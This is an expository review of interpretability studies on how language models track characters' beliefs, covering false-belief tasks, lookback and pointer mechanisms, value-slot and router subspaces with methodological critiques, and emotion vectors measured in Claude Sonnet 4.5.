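Psychologists test whether children can understand mistakes like Carla's about the meeting. In a false-belief task, someone has to say what a character believes when that belief differs from the facts. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept track of what Sally saw instead of just reporting where the marble is.

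The test works only if the two answers differ. If Sally had stayed and watched, both would be "in the box", and nobody could tell whether the child had thought about her. Language models get mixed results on written versions of such tests, and critics call their success superficial and fragile. Researchers have therefore studied the computation behind the models' answers.

### Early evidence from probes

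Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used BigToM, a collection of short stories for testing theory of mind. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor would think so. Probes on many heads could predict whether it was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting Noor's view, but on a group of heads in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80 percent. A classifier that adds up evidence from single words would have difficulty predicting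 Noor's view, because it depends on the combination of what she saw and what the statement claims.

Zhu and colleagues also steered the most informative heads towards a direction for false statements that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 percent, and its accuracy when the character knew the truth fell from 95 to 85 percent. Random directions had almost no effect. The share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 percent. In DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37 to 38 percent. Steering seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards the answer that suits an uninformed character, even when the character knew the truth.

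In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues added control tasks to rule out accidental correlations and found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better. These experiments show that a model's activations contain information about what Noor believes, but not how the model derives that information from the story.

### Stories that researchers can take apart

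To study the derivation, Prakash and colleagues needed stories in which they could change one element without making the rest incoherent. BigToM's stories rarely allow this. For example, if opening a gate releases a flood, the rest of the story makes no sense when the gate is changed to stay closed. So Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM from four templates, 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

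In a typical story, Bob and Carla (a different Carla from the one in the meeting) work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do themselves or observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. The model should therefore answer that Bob believes the bottle contains beer and that his belief about the cup is "unknown".

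A second version states who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, Bob also knows that the cup contains coffee, while Carla's belief about the bottle is still "unknown".

In these stories nobody believes anything false, because each container is filled once and its contents never change. CausalToM tests whether a model can separate what a character knows from what they don't. The Sally-Anne test requires this too, but it also requires the model to track Sally's outdated belief, which conflicts with the truth.

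Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models, and three scored above 80 percent on both versions. The table shows those three and two others for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy without statements about who sees whom (percent) | Accuracy with such statements (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without instruction training | 86.5 | 43.3 |
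| Gemma-3-27B | 52.7 | 38.8 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-14B differ most when the story states who sees whom, so training a model to follow instructions seems to help particularly with that part of the task. Prakash and colleagues did their main analysis on Llama-3-70B and repeated it on the other two successful models. They used 80 pairs of stories in each experiment and left out those the model answered incorrectly.

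### How the model gets from "Bob" to "beer"

As the model processes the story, it assigns each character, container and content an ordering ID, a label that records whether the item came first or second among items of its type. The label is stored in a small subspace of the activations. Bob, the bottle and beer have the first ID of their type, and Carla, the cup and coffee have the second. Prakash and colleagues took the idea from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who found in 2024 that editing such labels changes which attribute a model associates with which entity.

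The model uses the IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where an attendant writes the same number on two tickets, pins one to your coat and gives you the other. When you return, the attendant matches the tickets and hands you the coat. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of information called the source. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token, next to the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. If the pointer matches the address, attention brings the payload to the later token.

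In terms of the attention operation, the pointer produces the query, the address produces the key, and the payload produces the value. The weight that the later token gives to the earlier one is

weight ∝ exp((W_Q r_later) · (W_K r_earlier) / √d)

where r is the residual stream at each position, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices that produce the query and key, and d is the number of entries in each. Two copies of the same ID give a large dot product and therefore a large weight.

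Suppose the prompt asks what Bob believes the bottle contains and ends with "Answer:". By then, the position of "beer" in the story holds copies of the IDs for Bob and the bottle, together with the ID for beer. The position of "coffee" holds the corresponding IDs for Carla, the cup and coffee. The model retrieves the IDs of "Bob" and "bottle" at those words in the question and passes them to the final colon, where it produces an answer.

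The binding lookback comes next. The pointer at the colon now represents "first character, first container", which matches the address at "beer". The lookback retrieves the payload there, which is beer's ordering ID, "first content". The model has now identified which content to report but has not yet retrieved the word "beer".

The answer lookback uses the ID now at the colon as a pointer. The pointer matches the copy of that ID at "beer" and retrieves the payload, which this time is the word itself. Programmers call this arrangement, in which one reference leads to another, a double pointer.

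If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer stands for "first character, second container", which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode for the two lookbacks has no rule for this case, so it doesn't explain how the model produces that answer after a failed match.

The experiments locate the stages in different layers of Llama-3-70B, which has 80.

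| Information | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of the character and container (source) | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Copies of those IDs (address) and the content's ID (payload) | The content word in the story | 33–38 |
| The content's ID (pointer for the answer lookback) | The final colon | 34–52 |
| The answer word (payload) | The final colon | After 56 |

### Swapping a reference and swapping a word

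The main evidence comes from an interchange intervention, in which Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the final colon from a donor story into the original story, one layer at a time. In the original, Bob has beer and Carla has coffee, and the right answer is "coffee", the second content. In the donor, the right answer is "tea", the first content.

Copying a layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer" in nearly every pair. "Beer" is wrong for both stories, but it is the first content in the original. Copying a layer after 56 made it answer "tea".

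In the earlier layers, the activations at the colon carried a reference to "the first content", which means tea in the donor story and beer in the original. If they had already held the finished answer, the swap would have produced "tea", as it did in the later layers. After the answer lookback, the same position carries the word itself, so the model outputs "tea" whichever story the activations are placed in. The experiment therefore separates the model's reference to an answer from the answer itself, which neither a probe nor a steering vector would do alone.

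Another experiment tested the information stored at the content words. The donor story had the same two sentences in the opposite order, so beer was the second content. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the donor, which changed only what the model had recorded about their order. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model answered with the other content, even though the text still contained the correct one.

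They also swapped the IDs at the source, where the characters and containers first appear. The answer didn't change, which the hypothesis predicts because the pointer and the address are copies of the same source and still match. They then repeated the swap while holding the activations at the content words fixed, so that the pointer changed but the address didn't. Now the model gave the other content, and the effect appeared in layers 20 to 34. The first result alone would be weak evidence, since many edits leave an answer unchanged, but the two results together are hard to explain without two copies that have to match.

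To find out how much of the activations each variable takes up, they replaced only a subspace:

h_new = P h_donor + (I − P) h_original

Here P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. The researchers collected activations from 500 samples and calculated the main directions in them, then used 80 examples to learn which directions to swap and another 80 for validation. The pointer needed only 20 of the 8,192 dimensions at the colon, and the payload needed 33. The search could only include or exclude directions, so it had much less freedom to force a match than the most flexible methods.

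Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B when they swapped whole vectors. They didn't search for the subspaces in these models because of the amount of compute it would take.

### How the model uses what a character saw

The binding and answer lookbacks involve little specific to beliefs. They would work equally well for answering "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The model has to do more when the story states that Bob can see Carla, because Bob then knows about a cup he never touched.

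Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence that states who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the tokens of the question and answer as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the model retrieves information about the observed character and adds it to what the observer knows.

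To test this, they used stories in which the character in the question can't see the other character, so the right answer is "unknown". They took activations from donor stories, in which the character can see the other one, and swapped them in at three sets of positions. They then checked whether the model named the content that the character would have seen.

| Positions replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
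|---|---|
| The sentences about who sees whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing either set of positions alone had no effect, but replacing both did. Prakash and colleagues interpret this to mean that in these layers the model has made the two copies but not yet matched them. If only one copy is replaced, it no longer matches the other, so the lookback fails.

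The gap could also arise if the model copies the information directly to the question, using different attention heads at different layers. If the researchers replaced only the visibility sentences at layer 27, some heads would already have copied the old information. If they replaced only the question tokens, later heads would still copy the old information from the sentences. Either way, the model would receive conflicting information, even if it used no pointer or address. The evidence for the answer lookback is stronger, because swapping its pointer produced a specific answer that we wouldn't expect from simple copying.

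Prakash and colleagues are also unsure what the visibility lookback retrieves. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences and found that the model needs information from those sentences. They attribute the effect in the early layers to the model having to fetch the characters' ordering IDs first. But accuracy stayed low after layer 15, particularly when they blocked both the sentence about the observed character's action and the first visibility sentence. They suspect that the lookback retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to look up Carla's cup when working out what Bob believes. They couldn't establish this with only two characters.

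### A test with false beliefs

Prakash and colleagues also ran some of the swaps on Llama-3-70B with BigToM, whose characters can have false beliefs. In Noor's story, the pitcher holds oat milk and then almond milk. The ordering IDs distinguish the first milk from the second, so if Noor doesn't know about the change, choosing between the IDs can amount to choosing between what Noor believes and what is true.

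In the original example, the right answer was "almond milk", the second of two alternatives. The donor was an unrelated story whose right answer, "thrilling plot", came first. Swapping the activations at the last token between layers 33 and 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first alternative in the original story. After layer 59, the same swap produced "thrilling plot". This closely matches the pointer and payload results from CausalToM, although the stories have almost nothing in common.

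The visibility results were similar too. Replacing the sentence about what the character saw changed the answer up to layer 17, replacing the question changed it after layer 26, and replacing both changed it at every layer. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment with BigToM's stories.

In both datasets, the pointer refers to the position of the right content, which suggests that the model uses the same procedure. But it encodes the pointer in substantially different subspaces, so someone who wanted to monitor what a model attributes to people couldn't assume that a subspace found in restaurant stories would work elsewhere.

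### More people and longer texts

When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and content, all three models still succeeded without visibility statements, but none consistently solved the version with them. In further swaps on Qwen2.5-14B, they found the binding and answer lookbacks in the version the model could solve. These experiments don't show how a model would handle several people who have each seen different things.

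Ordering IDs also become less reliable as lists get longer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger designed a swap whose result depends on whether the model retrieves by position, by name or by a direct pointer to the answer. In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. The donor's question is about Ann, who is second in the donor's list and loves pie there. After the swap, a model that uses Ann's position should answer "jam", one that uses her name should answer "ale", and one that uses a direct pointer to the donor's answer should answer "pie".

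In longer lists of 20 three-item groups, position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour, and the name and the direct pointer mattered more. Many of the other answers there came from nearby groups. A formula combining all three predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95 percent agreement, and the pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues' account of ordering IDs probably describes the simplest case of a mixed system. A model following a long email thread would probably have to rely more on names.

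### What the stories give away

The stories also state much of what people ordinarily have to infer. Nobody says that Carla can't hear Ana's news about the meeting, so a reader has to infer it from the fact that she left the room. In CausalToM, by contrast, the prompt describes how characters form beliefs and who can observe whom. BigToM doesn't explain the rule, but the version of Noor's story in which she misses the swap states that she "does not see" it. The experiments show how a model uses such information, but not how it would infer from a closed door or a late arrival what someone had missed.

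The interventions also explain only right answers. Gemma-3-27B correctly answered 39 percent of the questions with visibility statements. On the others, it may have failed to assign the IDs, matched them incorrectly, or retrieved the right content but failed to apply the rule about who knows what. Researchers would need to run similar interventions on wrong answers to distinguish these causes.

In the restaurant story, the model stores pieces of information at the content words and visibility sentences, then combines them once a question names a character and a container. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a related result for objects in boxes, where models don't build up a complete state of the world as they process each change. If models treat people the same way, a probe at the end of a story could fail to find a belief that the model would work out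 correctly when asked. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting a specific statement about the milk before recording the activations.

Researchers have also reported a lookback-like result for the beliefs of users in a conversation. But when a text states a belief directly, as in "Carla thinks the meeting is at three", the model doesn't have to derive it from what Carla saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which builds on the work of Prakash and colleagues, finds that a belief stated this way reaches the same small subspace, the value slot, without any lookback. It also finds that a separate router determines whether the model answers from the belief or from the facts.

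## How a model keeps a belief apart from the facts

Given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.", a capable language model will complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". It has to keep both colours available and pick the right one for each completion. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a July 2026 preprint, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han tried to find where in the model this separation happens.

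Steele, Wen and Han conclude that the model stores both colours in the same way and chooses between them only when it reaches the question. It could instead have labelled each colour when storing it, so that part of the activations at "blue" stood for "blue, according to Anna". They call the small subspace that holds the colour the value slot, and the one that makes the choice the router.

### Searching for the part that turns "blue" into "red"

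The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. The model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. It also reads a donor text in which the colour is red. When researchers copy a small part of the activations from the donor text into the model's run on the original text and leave the rest unchanged, the model answers "red".

The difficulty is finding that small part among thousands of dimensions. Prakash and colleagues calculated the main directions in the activations and then kept or dropped each one. Steele, Wen and Han used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that can turn the directions freely. It takes a few perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them,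 using the same formula as Prakash and colleagues with P = R Rᵀ. It then checks how probable the donor's colour has become as the model's answer and adjusts R to make it more probable:

loss = −log p(donor's colour after the swap)

The search repeats this over many pairs of texts. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout, and only R changes.

### Controls against shortcuts

A model can often answer such questions correctly without tracking anyone's belief, for example by repeating the last colour in the text. The researchers therefore randomised the order of the clauses and compared the model's accuracy in the two orders. If accuracy differs a lot, the model is probably relying on clause order.

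A model could also answer correctly by repeating the only colour it has read, so every item that requires it to infer a belief, or separate a belief from the truth, mentions two colours. In one check, a 3B model that can't work out what one person thinks another believes scored 94 percent on such questions when the text mentioned one colour, and 28 percent when it mentioned two. The simplest items, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" on its own, still mention only one colour, so a model can solve them by copying.

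The last control concerns the swaps. Replacing any part of the activations might change the answer, so Steele, Wen and Han also swapped random subspaces of the same size. To find out whether a subspace that controls one kind of answer also controls another, they calculated

transfer = (flips on the other question − random floor) / (flips on its own question − random floor)

A transfer of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one on the other question, and 1 means it controls both questions equally well. Transfer was measured on 72 to 96 items that the search had not used.

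### Stated and inferred beliefs

The text can simply state a belief, as with Anna and the cup. It can also leave the belief for the reader to infer:

"Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is"

The right answer is "blue", because Carol missed the second coat of paint. The researchers searched for one subspace that controls answers about stated beliefs and another for inferred beliefs, then tested each on the other kind of belief. On base models, which have had no instruction training, the transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97. Random subspaces had no effect. These models therefore seem to represent the colour in much the same subspace whether the text states Carol's belief or the model has to infer it.

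The two subspaces each have eight dimensions and overlap in about three. The cosines between the closest directions are only 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for inferred beliefs still controlled stated ones (0.89), but the subspace for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones less well than before (0.47). The researchers suggest that instruction training adds something specific to the inference. This asymmetry may be peculiar to Qwen, since OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from another model family, doesn't show it.

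One test of whether the model uses what Carol saw is to edit the text so that she sees Ben instead of Anna. This edit changed the answer to Ben's colour in 99 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and about as often in Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. When the text already stated a belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in every case in the Qwen models and in 95 percent of cases in Mistral.

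The researchers attribute the inferred answers to the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. The researchers' edit shows that the answer depends on the sentence about who saw whom, but they didn't trace how that information moves through the model. The lookback is a plausible explanation, but nobody has checked it directly in these models.

They also tested what happens when the two sources conflict, using 80 items and the commercial model GPT-4o mini, whose activations they couldn't examine. Each text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then described somebody painting it a different colour. If the character saw this happen, the model switched to the new colour 91 percent of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 84 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating the last colour mentioned. When the text repeated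 the stated belief at the end, the model always went back to it.

### A slot for the colour and a router for the question

The next experiments used the original pair of sentences, in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. If the slot recorded that a colour was Anna's belief, a subspace that controls answers about her belief should have little effect on answers about reality. The subspace had nearly the same effect on both. The table shows this transfer, along with a similar measure for the routers.

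| Model | Transfer of the value slot between belief and reality | Largest transfer of a router to the other kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The slot result held at five layers of a 7B model, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through. It also held when the researchers used materials instead of colours.

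This is less surprising than it may sound, because a subspace that encodes which colour word the model has just read would behave in the same way, whether or not the word belongs to a belief. In the paper that introduced distributed alignment search, a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another could similarly be broken down into representations of the words themselves. Steele, Wen and Han claim only that the slot is a general place for a value, and that the difference between belief and reality must come from elsewhere.

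They looked for it at the last token of the question. Their donor text gives a belief about a different object and colour, such as Ben's belief that a bowl is green. They copied a small part of the activations at the end of this text into the end of "The cup is", which the models normally complete with the real colour, red. If the copied part held a colour, the model should now answer "green". If it only selected beliefs over facts, the model should answer "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be.

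The models always answered "blue" rather than "green". The researchers could also use a donor text about reality to turn a question about Anna's belief into one about the facts, and the model then answered "red". As in Prakash and colleagues' experiment with beer and tea, neither text would have produced the answer on its own.

The routers for belief and for reality are separate. When the researchers substituted one for the other, it had at most 28 percent of the correct router's effect in any run. This was below the 30 percent limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router they found using the word "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect a particular verb.

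Something at the colour words must still mark which colour is Anna's, because otherwise the router would have nothing to select by. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at a colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word belonged to the belief clause or the reality clause. The score alone means little, since the words "believes" and "in reality" already identify the clause, but it shows that the information is available at the colour word, outside the value slot. Steele, Wen and Han suggest that the router may be close to what Prakash and colleagues call a pointer. If so, attention could match it to this mark at "blue" and retrieve the colour. Steele, Wen and Han haven't tested this, which would require intervening on the queries and keys.

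### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A cup that isn't green now may be believed to be green, be shown as green in a painting, or have been green yesterday. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models handle these contexts in the same way. They used three models of about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Pythia and Falcon families.

The researchers searched for a subspace that controls the model's answer for hypothetical sentences ("If things were different, the cup would be green") and applied it unchanged to sentences about beliefs, paintings and the past. The average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon. They had decided beforehand to count 0.7 or higher as a shared mechanism, so Qwen and Falcon only just passed. Paintings were a partial exception, because subspaces found with them transferred less well.

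The router for Anna's belief may therefore be part of a general mechanism for handling anything a text marks as different from the present facts. A model could use this mechanism to keep Anna's blue cup apart from the red one without treating Anna as someone with a mind. Nobody has tested whether the routers for beliefs and paintings are as separate from each other as the routers for belief and reality.

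### From 3 billion to 7 billion parameters

Without worked examples in the prompt, the three 3B models failed the visibility test with Carol and the two painters, while the three 7B models passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

The small models failed in different ways. Pythia-2.8b relied on the last colour, and its accuracy halved when the painter whom Carol saw went first. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87 percent, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. Falcon3-3B was unreliable in general. Steele, Wen and Han showed both failure and success only in the Qwen family, so the other models on either side of the boundary differ in more than size.

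The boundary also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, the 3B model reached 87 percent regardless of the order. It could apparently infer what Carol believes but needed the examples to identify the task. Worked examples didn't help it separate a belief from a conflicting fact. It learned to rely on the order of the clauses instead, while Qwen2.5-7B rose to 95 percent.

A model below the boundary can still have a router. In the companion study, Steele and colleagues found one in Qwen2.5-3B that selects between a painting and reality.

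### Did the search find the model's own mechanism?

Distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the answer, so the directions it finds might fit the task without being something the model normally uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they achieved 100 percent accuracy in matching language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence.

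Steele, Wen and Han searched only linear subspaces, which rules out the extreme flexibility in this proof. That restriction is reasonable on current evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing, in non-linear form, a variable that affects its output. But a linear search can still find structure that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher scores with linear maps than the network achieved on the task, and they suspect that these maps had partly learned the task themselves. In another of their experiments, maps failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training. The tests of the value slot and routers were easier because they used new combinations of words from a small set.

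A linear swap can also work for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated. Suppose the search finds the direction

v = (u + w) / √2

where u differs between the two texts but has no effect on later layers, and w could change the answer but is normally the same in both texts. Copying the value along v from one text to the other also moves the activations along w. The swap then changes the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use when it reads either text normally.

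To answer this objection, Steele, Wen and Han deleted the routers during normal runs, without any donor text:

h_new = h − R Rᵀ h

Deleting the routers' subspaces lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 96 to 0 percent on questions about beliefs and from 100 to 2 percent on questions about reality. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60 to 0 percent on beliefs and from 77 to 2 percent on reality. Deleting random subspaces of the same size had little effect. The researchers conclude that the models use these routers in their ordinary processing.

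The deletion is good evidence that the subspaces matter, but it doesn't fully exclude a dormant pathway. Deleting the mixed direction v would shift the activations along w by −(u·h + w·h)/2, which could also change the answer. Both the slot and the routers are in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues argue is less prone to such misleading directions. They found theirs inside MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the output.

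A more recent objection concerns the size of the effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared intervening on learned subspaces with copying the entire activation vector at the same place. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole vector did, although one would expect the whole to have at least as much effect as any part. The effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the vector must have moved the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the network's natural effect instead of making the change as large as possible.

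They also found learned effects at places where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. This matters for the slot and the routers because the claim about them is partly about their location. Steele, Wen and Han compared their subspaces with random ones but not with whole-vector copies. The missing comparison is more important given the results of the companion study, in which Steele and colleagues tried to control Qwen2.5-3B with the average difference between activations for paintings and for reality, which can be computed without a search. This flipped the answer 58 percent of the time, the same rate as a random direction, while a single learned direction flipped it 88 percent of the time.

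One of the researchers' own checks also failed. If a question already asks about a belief, copying in the belief router should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some answers. The researchers suspect that the donor texts push the activations slightly outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this general problem with interventions.

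The strongest reply to these objections is that the findings extended to cases the search didn't train on. A subspace found with stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and a router found with "believes" also worked with other verbs. This would be unlikely if the search had only fit one set of sentences. The results support a real division between storing a value and selecting it, but the exact subspaces and their locations are less certain.

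### What colour questions leave out

The experiments use three short sentence patterns and a small set of colours. The texts state what is true and either what the character believes or what she saw. The model only has to name a colour, but a person who understands that Carla has the wrong time for the meeting can also predict when she will arrive.

The value slot might not control such a prediction. In the companion study, Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace that completely controlled which colour the model reported had no effect on who received the object. A different subspace controlled the recipient. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. The texts contained no beliefs, but the results show that a subspace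 can control which colour a model reports without fully controlling what the model infers from that colour.

The results on beliefs about beliefs are preliminary. In these items, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Base models up to 32B failed without help, but a prompt that led them through the two steps raised the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 to nearly 100 percent. The instruction-trained 7B version scored 94 percent without such a prompt. In that model, the slot for simple beliefs also controlled nested ones, with a transfer of 0.90. In a 14B model, the nested belief had its own router. Steele, Wen and Han tested each of these two mechanisms in only one model.

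Steele and colleagues found the same combination of a shared slot and a separate router when a text distinguished someone's past beliefs from their current ones. The models had much more trouble with beliefs that a character only might hold. In a text where a character might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, the models often answered "red" even when asked about the possible belief.

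## How a model represents what speakers feel

To understand Ben's remark about Carla and the new meeting time, a model has to infer a feeling that nobody has named and attribute it to Carla, who isn't in the room. A model that only registers emotional words will take the remark literally. The most detailed study of how a model makes such inferences is by Sofroniew and colleagues, on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

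### From stories to emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a traveller whose flight is late. This produced about 205,000 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In a story for "nervous", a player paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms and memorises the trophies in the display case.

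The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = (mean activation over the stories about e) − (mean activation over all emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction. It doesn't remove everything else, and the researchers noticed that activity along the vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion. They therefore had a model write dialogues without any feelings or pleasantries, and calculated the main directions along which the activations vary in these neutral texts. They took enough directions to account for half of the variance and removed them from each vector:

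v_e (cleaned) = v_e − U Uᵀ v_e

The columns of U are the neutral directions. The main findings also held without this step. To measure how active an emotion is at a token, the researchers project that token's activations onto the cleaned vector, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

In large collections of other documents, including real chats, each vector was most active in passages that show the corresponding emotion. The vectors also raise the probability of related words in the model's output, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector.

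Similar emotions have similar vectors. The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most accounts for 26 percent of their variance and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Another direction accounts for 15 percent and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense the emotions are. Psychologists have long used these two dimensions to describe human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the match surprising, and expect that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might produce a similar arrangement.

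### The situation or the vocabulary

A story written without the word "desperate" can still contain the words that usually surround it. In one of the stories for that emotion, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is about to be arrested. Someone who only counted the words in the story could make a good guess at the emotion.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz measured how well a story's emotion can be guessed from its words alone. The original stories are not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5-7B had written under the same instructions. He represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, which ignore word order and context, and then built emotion directions using the original method. On new topics, these directions picked the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing.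 Directions built from only the 12 emotion words reached 28 to 33 percent. On comments written by people, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score only slightly.

A vector that is active for desperate characters could be responding to the vocabulary of desperation. In a better test, Sofroniew and colleagues keep the words almost constant and vary a number. A user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and X rises from a safe dose of the painkiller to a dangerous one. The researchers measure the vectors' activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They report that as the dose rises, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. A large number isn't frightening by itself, so the model has to combine it with information about the drug.

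The researchers followed another version of the prompt through the model's layers. In it, the user has just taken either 1000 or 8000 mg, feels great, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs between the two doses, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, and the gap is widest at the colon before the reply.

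The user is equally cheerful in both versions, yet the vector is already more active on the user's own words, so it can't be tracking what the user feels there. Sofroniew and colleagues think it reflects an assessment of the situation, which gives good reason for fear even though nobody is afraid. This makes it harder to read a user's state from the vectors, because the same activity could mean either that the user is terrified or that the situation warrants fear.

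Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't explain results of this kind, and says the graded scenarios and the steering experiments are most likely to provide evidence about the model itself. The model may well have learned from texts about overdoses to associate 8000 mg of Tylenol with poisoning, but that association is with the dose and the drug together, and a list of emotional words doesn't contain it.

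Two other tests show the same change from early to late layers. In the first, a user writes that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in early layers differs mainly at "hard" or "good", but in late layers the difference persists through the description of the party, and "happy" is much more active before the reply when the marriage is going well. In the second, users write that they are or are not feeling some positive emotion. Early layers respond to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the activity has dropped to nearly zero when the user denies the feeling.

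### The user's message and the reply

A sympathetic reply often has much the same emotional tone as the message it answers. A vector that is active while the model processes a sad message could therefore represent either the user's sadness or the tone of the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion and the tone of the reply should differ. One user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Another complains that the last response was useless, and a third has put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended.

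The researchers compared the vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message with those at the colon before the reply. The values correlated at only 0.11, so the model doesn't simply carry the user's emotion over into its own turn. The "loving" vector was more active at the colon than at the full stop in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed.

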